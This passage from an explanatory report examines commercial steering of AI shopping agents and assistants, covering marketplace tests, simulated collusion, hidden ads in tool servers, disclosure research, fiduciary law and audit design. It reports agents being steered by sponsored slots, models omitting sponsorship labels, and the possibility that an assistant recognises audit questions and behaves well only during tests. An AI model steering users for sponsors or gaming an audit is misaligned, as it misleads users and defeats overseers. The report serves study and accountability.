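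A deal between Meta and Amazon could restore Muse's access without helping users much. If Meta agreed that Muse would show Amazon's sponsored products, or accepted a share of each sale, Muse would still steer people who had used it to avoid Amazon's ads. No such terms have been reported, but both companies have more to gain from them than customers, who are not part of the negotiations.

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) argues that neither marketplaces nor users should have the final say over whether an AI agent is admitted to a marketplace. If marketplaces can veto AI agents, they can use security as an excuse to exclude competitors, and developers will invest less in building good agents. If users have an unconditional right to send an AI agent, its maker may neglect risks to other people. Zhang and Xu propose requiring marketplaces to admit any AI agent that meets a verifiable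 standard covering matters such as security and user consent. Their argument rests on a theoretical model. The standard would establish that an AI agent is safe to admit, but not that it is loyal to its user.

### How easily a shop can steer an AI agent

An online shop still decides what a visiting AI agent sees first. *CAVEAT* tested the effect on nine imitation marketplaces. Each task had exactly one best product, such as the cheapest laptop that met the user's requirements. The agents shopped on two versions of each site, with the same products and prices. One version was neutral, and the other used eight common sales techniques, including sponsored listings, fake-looking urgency and fees that appeared late.

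| AI agents tested | Bought the best product, neutral site | Bought the best product, steering site |
|---|---|---|
| Five model families, about 70 products per task | 78.6% | 17.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with little reasoning, same tasks | 91.0% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with more reasoning, 2,112 products | 90.0% | 0% |

In the last test, the model stopped on the first of 88 pages of results in all 50 attempts. It bought something that met the requirements, but a better product was further down. A person would probably have stopped early too, so part of the failure is one that people share, though users might have hoped that software would search further.

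Another test measured the effect of a sponsored position alone. When an inferior product was in its normal place, the AI agent looked at it in 45 of 60 attempts and never bought it. When the researchers moved the product to a sponsored slot near the top, the agent looked at it every time and bought it 48 times. Because the agent had usually looked at the product even in its normal place, the slot must have changed how the agent judged the product as well as whether it found it.

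These numbers are probably worse than they would be in a real shop. The sites used all eight techniques at once and never promoted the best product, though a real marketplace sometimes does. The score also counts a nearly perfect purchase as a failure. Better models resisted more. On the general shopping site, with about 70 products per task, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best one 52% of the time with little reasoning and 90% with more.

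The researchers also raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 2,112-product tasks from zero to 80% by instructing it to write down the user's goal before browsing and check its choice before buying. The maker of an independent AI agent could easily add these instructions, but a marketplace that added them to its own agent would undermine its ad sales.

#### Harm without an agreement

Sellers can also adapt to AI agents by rewriting product descriptions in ways that models respond to. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulated a marketplace and six sellers, each learning by trial and error what earned it the most. The marketplace ranked the sellers' products and chose how much weight to give their bids for position. The sellers chose their bids and how aggressively to write their descriptions.

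The AI agent in this simulation was a formula. It scored each product on quality and price and added a bonus for things that shouldn't matter, such as a high position or a badge. The chance that it bought a product was

*e*<sup>*U*</sup> ÷ (the sum of *e*<sup>*U*</sup> over all products)

where *U* is the product's score. Suppose there are only two products, and a good one scores 1 while a poor one scores 0.5. The AI agent buys the good one 62% of the time. If the poor one gains a bonus of 2 for being at the top, that falls to 18%.

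Affonso ran the simulation 100 times for 20,000 rounds each and measured the shopper's benefit, quality minus price. When only the marketplace learned, the benefit fell by 27.0% compared with a fair market. When only the sellers learned, it rose by 9.6%, because sellers of better products earned more per sale and could afford more persuasive descriptions. When both learned, it fell by 37.1%, more than the roughly 17% loss from adding the two separate effects. The loss was larger because a marketplace that sold its top positions let poor products into the places where persuasive descriptions worked best.

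Nobody in the simulation made an agreement, so a competition authority looking for a secret deal would find none. The size of the loss depends heavily on the biases Affonso built in. These come from measurements of real models, such as a test in which Claude Sonnet 4 chose from the top half of a list 77% of the time, but newer models may be less biased. The simulated AI agent also never learned and always bought one of the six products, whereas a real marketplace that treated shoppers this badly might lose some of them.

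#### Ads that only the AI agent sees

AI agents can also encounter ads outside shops. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for models to call outside tools such as a product search. The tool's answer goes to the model, and the user may never see it. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) looked for ads among 101,363 openly accessible tool servers in November 2026. They found evidence of advertising on 579 (0.57%), and 226 returned ads when queried.

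Such ads are therefore rare, but only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads had an explicit sponsored label, and 65% of the links hid where they led. Poor labelling matters more here than on a web page, because the user learns of the ad only if the model mentions it. Even when an ad has a label, the model may leave it out, as most models in the flight experiments did with sponsorships.

Many of the ads were links that earned the tool's operator a commission. Such a link can be harmless if the operator added it to a result that would have appeared anyway. The study can't show how often users receive these ads, because it couldn't measure how many people use the tools and it left out servers that require a login. But 173 advertising networks already offer to reach AI agents, which suggests that many businesses expect the market to grow.

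### The case that AI agents weaken platforms

If AI agents are as hard to influence as Shahidi and colleagues expect, marketplaces will have little influence left to sell. *AI Agents and the Attention Lemons Problem in Two-Sided Ad Markets* (Hasan, 2025) models the effect on ad prices. Suppose advertisers pay $10 for a thousand views by people and consider views by AI agents worthless, but can't tell the two apart. If AI agents make 30% of visits, a thousand views are worth $7. In Hasan's model, a website does better by charging AI agents for entry than by blocking them or doing nothing. Amazon did something similar when it blocked Muse in September and then began to discuss terms.

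The sponsored-slot test suggests that ads may influence AI agents. Sponsors who learn this might pay as much to reach an AI agent as to reach a person.

Even a perfectly honest AI agent would not always lower prices. In the model by Guo and colleagues, a marketplace hosts two of three competing products, and AI gives shoppers access to the third. If the marketplace had hosted only the best and the worst, an assistant that recommends the two most suitable products to each shopper lowers the prices of both. If it had hosted the two better products, the same assistant can raise their prices. The maker of the middle product may prefer to charge its existing customers more, because attracting bargain hunters would mean cutting its price for everyone.

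Accurate recommendations can leave some shoppers worse off. Suppose someone used to buy a $62 coffee machine worth $100 to them, a gain of $38. An assistant now shows it at $60 beside a $35 machine worth $70 to them. The first is still the better buy, with a gain of $40, but the shopper focuses on the difference in price, chooses the second and gains only $35. An AI agent that made the choice itself would avoid this mistake.

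Whether AI agents weaken marketplaces depends on whether they can get into them and compare offers elsewhere, and on whether the agents' makers accept money from the sellers the agents choose among. Amazon is now contesting agents' access through contracts and technical blocks. A direct test would be to give Muse, Dots and Alexa for Shopping the same shopping list and compare what each one paid, including fees, with the cheapest suitable offer on any site. Amazon's ad revenue will eventually provide evidence too, since sponsored listings should sell for less if AI agents ignore them. Jassy said in October that few customers were buying through outside AI agents, so that revenue offers little evidence so far.

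## Disclosure, duties of loyalty and audits, 2005 to 2026

Doctors, brokers and estate agents had conflicts of interest long before AI agents did, so there is evidence on how well the usual remedies work. The most common remedy is to require advisers to disclose their conflicts. In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) observe that nearly every policy against conflicts of interest includes disclosure, and that some include nothing else.

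### Disclosing the conflict

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that advisers gave more biased advice when their conflict of interest was disclosed, and that people did not discount the advice enough. The 147 participants, all students, acted as estimators or advisers, according to Cain's dissertation of the same title. Advisers examined a jar of coins closely and made suggestions to the estimators. Each estimator read a suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and guessed its value. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses, as did some advisers. Other advisers earned more if the estimator guessed too high.

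| Adviser earned more from | Average advice | Average guess | Average error | Estimator's earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses (disclosed) | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 | $1.64 |
| High guesses (not disclosed) | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 | $1.59 |
| High guesses (disclosed) | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 | $1.25 |

The jars held $18.16 on average. Disclosure raised the conflicted advisers' suggestions by $4. Estimators became warier, guessing about $6 below the suggestion instead of about $3.35 below it, but this did not fully offset the increase. With disclosure, their average guess was almost exactly right, but individual guesses varied so much that the typical error grew. Their earnings fell, though the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

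An undisclosed conflict seems harmless in this table because people tended to underestimate the jars, so inflated advice was often closer to the truth. To avoid that problem, a second experiment had 261 people estimate the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,500. Those with an undisclosed conflict suggested $236,000, and those who had to disclose it suggested $255,000. Estimators again earned less when they knew about the conflict.

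Loewenstein and colleagues think some advisers exaggerate more because they expect listeners to discount what they hear, while others feel freer to mislead someone they have already warned. Listeners also find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students about facts such as the US population, after suggesting an answer that was 50% too high or too low. Warning students that the suggestion came from someone who wanted a high or a low answer had no significant effect on their answers.

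Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. In another experiment, people chose between two dice, one with clearly better prizes. Some advisers would win something only if the person they advised picked the worse die. When these advisers recommended the worse die, 52% of people followed the advice if they didn't know about the conflict of interest, and 81% did if the adviser had disclosed it. People who were told of the conflict trusted the advice less, but felt that refusing it would amount to calling the adviser corrupt.

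That pressure should be weaker with an AI assistant, since few people worry about offending software. It was also weaker when the disclosure came from someone other than the adviser, when people had time to think, and when they chose in private, as most users of an assistant already do. The tendency to exaggerate could remain, though, because the people who write an assistant's instructions may feel freer to steer users once the terms of service mention paid recommendations. In the book experiment, the chatbot kept most of its influence despite a warning and labels.

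Some laboratory experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020) reply in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that those experiments made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying. Cain has an interest in defending his earlier results, but the objection applies well to AI assistants, because a recommendation for the $420 flight looks like any other.

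Disclosure worked better when people also received advice from someone without a conflict of interest, but only if they saw both pieces of advice at the same time, knew which adviser had the conflict, and found that adviser's suggestion clearly biased. A labelled ad below an independent answer, as in ChatGPT, comes fairly close to these conditions. A single recommendation with a note that the platform may earn a commission doesn't meet them, because it gives people no independent advice to compare it with.

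### Banning the commission

Britain tried a stronger remedy. From the start of 2013, its financial regulator barred advisers from taking commission from the companies whose retail investments they recommended. Clients had to pay the adviser an agreed fee instead.

The consultancy Europe Economics reviewed the results for the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), in 2014. Sales had fallen for products that had paid high commissions and risen for those that had paid little or nothing, as one would expect if commissions had been distorting advice. But Britain raised the qualifications that advisers needed at the same time, so better training may explain part of the change. Sales are also only an indirect measure of whether the advice suited customers.

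The ban probably made advice harder to get for people with little money. The *Financial Advice Market Review* (2016), by the Treasury and the FCA, found that the share of firms asking for a minimum portfolio of more than £100,000 rose from 13% in 2013 to 32% in 2015. A fee of several hundred pounds makes little sense for someone with £5,000 to invest, who might have got advice without a visible charge under the old system. Access later recovered somewhat. The share of adults who had taken regulated advice in the previous year rose from about 6% in 2017 to 8% in 2020.

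Some conflicts of interest remained after commissions ended. Some advisers on pension transfers charged clients only if the transfer went ahead. The FCA's starting assumption was that most people should keep a pension that guaranteed an income for life, yet between 2015 and 2018 advisers recommended that 69% of their clients give theirs up. In 2020 the FCA banned most of these conditional fees. An AI agent that charges its user only when it buys something would have the same incentive to recommend buying, even if it took no money from sellers.

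A similar ban for AI assistants would remove the $42 commission on the more expensive flight. It would probably affect access less than the British ban did, because investors and subscribers, not commissions, pay for most free use of assistants today. But a platform could still sell ads or favour its own products, as Amazon allegedly did with the Kindle. Banning ads as well would remove a source of funding for free service, and in Ji and colleagues' model, users were sometimes better off with a limit on ads than with a ban.

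### Owing users loyalty

A duty of loyalty requires someone to put a client's interests ahead of their own. It covers any gain made at the client's expense, whereas a law against commissions covers one kind of payment, so a company may look for another. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the law professor Jack Balkin proposed that online companies should be fiduciaries, meaning that they would owe such a duty to their users. Balkin reasoned that people trust these companies with sensitive information, much as they trust a doctor or lawyer, and cannot see what happens to it. The duty he proposed was weaker than a doctor's and would have let companies continue to earn money from ads.

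Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to the idea of information fiduciaries in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Directors of a company incorporated in Delaware, as many large American companies are, already owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders. If closer tracking benefits shareholders but harms users, the directors cannot be loyal to both. Khan and Pozen also thought the comparison with doctors failed, because doctors do not normally earn a living by selling their patients' attention. They worried that a mild duty would make companies look trustworthy without changing their business model or reducing their dominance.

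Balkin replied that directors serve shareholders within the law, so if the law imposed a duty to users, directors would have to obey it. Andrew Tuch added in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2020) that companies already have both kinds of duty. For example, a fund manager's directors owe duties to its shareholders, while the firm owes loyalty to the people whose money it invests.

The replies answer the legal objection well, but not the economic one. Courts often make a disloyal fiduciary hand over what it gained. If one steered traveller in a thousand wins a case and gets the $42 the platform gained, the platform expects to lose about four cents per steered booking. Each successful claim would have to cost the platform more than $42,000 for individual claims alone to make steering unprofitable. A duty of loyalty therefore needs either large penalties or someone who can detect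 steering across many users.

A fiduciary duty seems to help customers where they can enforce it. In *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2019) compared sales of deferred annuities, a retirement product, in US states that did and did not impose the duty on brokers. The duty raised customers' risk-adjusted returns by about a quarter of a percentage point. But annuities leave a written record of prices and terms, which makes bad advice easier to prove than it would be in a chat with an AI assistant.

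OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This gives the directors more freedom to put users first, which weakens Khan and Pozen's objection. But only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, so it gives users no rights.

#### Assistants as fiduciaries

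Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, applies the idea to AI assistants, but bases the duty on how they are designed rather than on the information companies hold, as Balkin did. Erickson argues that a company that builds an assistant to talk like an understanding adviser invites people to treat it as one, and so should accept an adviser's duties. The company would have to disclose conflicts of interest, eliminate them, or have the assistant decline to answer if a conflict was harmful enough. If payday lenders had funded a platform, for example, its assistant would have to say so before giving advice about small-business loans.

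This gives too much weight to disclosure, which worked poorly in the experiments. Someone who is short of rent may take the loan despite the disclosure. A stricter version would let the platform accept a sponsor's payment only if it could show that it would have made the same recommendation without the payment.

Erickson also discusses the objection that an assistant is a tool, and people don't expect loyalty from tools. He replies that tools don't give personal advice on every part of a person's life, and that the duty could fall on the company anyway. He finds it harder to say how an assistant could put a user's interests first without overruling the user's wishes, for instance when someone asks which vape to buy. This problem matters less for steering, because a platform can follow a rule against recommending the $420 flight for a commission without knowing what is good for the user. It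 only has to ignore its own earnings when it chooses what to recommend.

### An agent of one's own

Kapoor and colleagues doubt that platforms will ever be loyal and would rather help users choose an assistant that a platform does not control. The "agent advocates" they propose would run on the user's device or in a private, encrypted part of a data centre. These assistants would browse shops and social media for the user, show the results without the platform's ads, and make switching services easier.

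This would require several changes at once:

- Capable models that anyone can download, and affordable computing power to run them. Kapoor and colleagues want governments to pay for some of this, because a company that gives away its model can stop doing so.
- Rules that prevent platforms from blocking AI agents, as Amazon has blocked Muse.
- Credentials that identify an AI agent and the person or company answerable for it, and perhaps certify that it owes its user loyalty.
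- Independent clearinghouses that check transactions between AI agents for fraud and collusion.

Kapoor and colleagues concede that earlier attempts to decentralise the internet mostly failed, and that platforms may offer a more convenient product. A company that makes agent advocates would face the same temptations as a platform and might later start taking sponsors' money. Downloadable models give some protection, since users could move to another company's agent built on the same model. It would also be harder to stop criminals from misusing AI agents that no large company controls.

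Users would also have to pay for an advocate. If an advocate cost $10 a month, that would be $120 a year. In the earlier example, steering cost the user an average of $12 per flight booking, so the advocate would save the user more than it cost only if the user booked more than ten flights a year or also saved money on other purchases. People who don't suspect steering will see no reason to pay. The few who do pay could help others by publishing what their advocates found, which would reveal differences in price and ranking.

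### The law in 2026

The US Federal Trade Commission Act already prohibits some of this conduct because it bans deceptive business practices. The FTC relied on that ban when it wrote to search engines about unlabelled ads in 2002 and 2013. OpenAI's promise that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers has some legal force under the same ban, since breaking a public promise that matters to consumers can be deceptive. A company that had promised nothing could still break the law by presenting paid recommendations as independent. But the FTC would first have to detect the steering, and it usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of the general ban.

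In January 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote to seven AI companies about advertising (Senator Markey's office, 2026). His letters went beyond ad placement and labelling. He asked OpenAI whether it had made, or intended to make, any advertising agreement that would affect how ChatGPT was trained or what it recommended. He also asked whether it had tested for misleading or manipulative recommendations, and whether data from a conversation about health could influence ads shown later. Answers were due by 12 February, but a senator acting alone cannot force a company to reply. Markey also noted that the FTC had deleted earlier warnings about chatbots and disguised advertising, though the deletion did not change the law behind them.

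In March Markey introduced the U.S. Senate's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), whose findings mention ads within answers and chatbots whose training subtly steers users towards products. The bill would ban advertising to minors through chatbots, according to *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), a post by EPIC, a privacy group that supports the bill. As introduced, it would also stop a chatbot from using what it learned about a minor in earlier sessions to shape its answers. This would protect minors' privacy and also reduce their reliance on a chatbot, because they could more easily leave one that remembers less about them.

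Senator Markey's office announced that the Senate Commerce Committee had approved the bill unanimously on 5 August. The committee first removed a provision that would have let individuals sue. Straight Arrow News' *The privacy paradox* explained that the bill then needed votes in the full Senate and the House. If it has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, a member of Congress will have to reintroduce it.

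The bill would not address the steering of adults, and OpenAI already says it shows no ads to users it believes are under 18. In *The Youth AI Privacy Act's Privacy Paradox*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Daly (2026) also objects that protecting only some users would require companies to collect more data, because they would have to work out who is a minor and may ask everyone for proof of age. A ban on undisclosed steering for all users would avoid this problem.

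#### Europe and Britain

Since 2022, EU consumer law has required companies to tell consumers clearly which search results are ads and which sellers have paid for a higher rank. This rule seems to cover an assistant that lists flights for a fee, although it was written for ranked lists, and a paragraph of advice has no obvious rank.

The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to label ads and explain the main reasons a user is seeing them. It also bans ads based on profiling minors. The largest platforms and search engines must pay for independent audits every year and give approved researchers access to some of their data. The audit and data-access duties apply only to services that the European Commission has designated, and the law was not written with AI assistants in mind. The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions,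 but only where this causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm, which probably does not include paying an extra $120 for a flight.

British law bans companies from paying for promotion in editorial content without making the payment clear, and the advertising industry's code requires ads to be obviously identifiable. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without going to court first. Such a fine could exceed the commissions on many flight bookings, but the regulator would have to prove that the commissions changed the assistant's answer.

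### Auditing the answers

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) defines commercial influence as the difference between how often an assistant recommends a product with the sponsor's intervention and how often it would without it.

An auditor could therefore put the same questions to two versions of an assistant that are identical except that one has a sponsor. Suppose an assistant without a sponsor recommends an airline in 20% of its answers, and the auditor wants to be able to detect a rise to 25%. The number of answers needed from each version is

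*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] ÷ (*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)²

where *p*<sub>1</sub> is 0.20 and *p*<sub>2</sub> is 0.25. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size if it exists. The expression in square brackets measures how much the answers vary by chance, and comes to 0.3475. So *n* is 7.84 × 0.3475 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,090 answers from each version.

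At one cent per answer, the test would cost about $22. Detecting a smaller rise, from 20% to 21%, would take about 25,600 answers per version. A test with 1,090 answers per version that found no difference at all could not rule out a rise of about three percentage points.

The auditor should ask both versions each question the same number of times, so that differences between questions cancel out. An auditor who checked 20 sponsors with no influence would wrongly flag one on average. The auditor could retest any flagged sponsor or use a stricter threshold from the start, which for 20 sponsors would require about 2,080 answers per version.

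Besides recommendation rates, an auditor should compare the prices of the recommended products, the caveats the assistant gives about them, the alternatives it leaves out, and the topics it raises. Qiu and Mei distinguish naming a product from subtler influence. For example, an assistant can answer a question about tiredness by suggesting vitamin deficiencies, without naming a brand, because supplement makers have paid.

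#### Why outsiders need the company's help

Outsiders can collect thousands of answers from the version of an assistant that a company offers, but they cannot switch off its sponsors. Every substitute for the missing version has a flaw:

- A paid account without ads may use a different model or different instructions.
- Answers from before a sponsorship deal may come from an older model, and prices may have changed since.
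- A competitor's assistant differs in many ways besides its sponsors.
- A developer who uses the model directly bypasses the instructions and documents that the platform adds in its own app.

The company can remove the sponsor and leave everything else unchanged. If the sponsor's money affects which documents the search selects, the company can rerun the search with all payments set to zero. Qiu and Mei point out that outside auditors usually cannot see the document collections or ranking scores. If the money affected training, a full comparison would need a second model trained without the sponsored material. That could be very expensive for a large model, so auditors might have to rely on contracts and training records.

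If an audit relies on the company, the company could recognise the auditor's questions and behave well only during the test. One solution is to require the platform to withhold every sponsor's influence from a small, random share of real conversations. An independent auditor would then compare those with the rest, under strict privacy rules. Advertising companies already use a similar method, withholding ads from some users to measure how many sales the ads produce. If 1% of conversations had no sponsor, an assistant would need only 109,000 relevant conversations to provide 1,090 without sponsors, and the much larger group with sponsors would make the comparison more precise.
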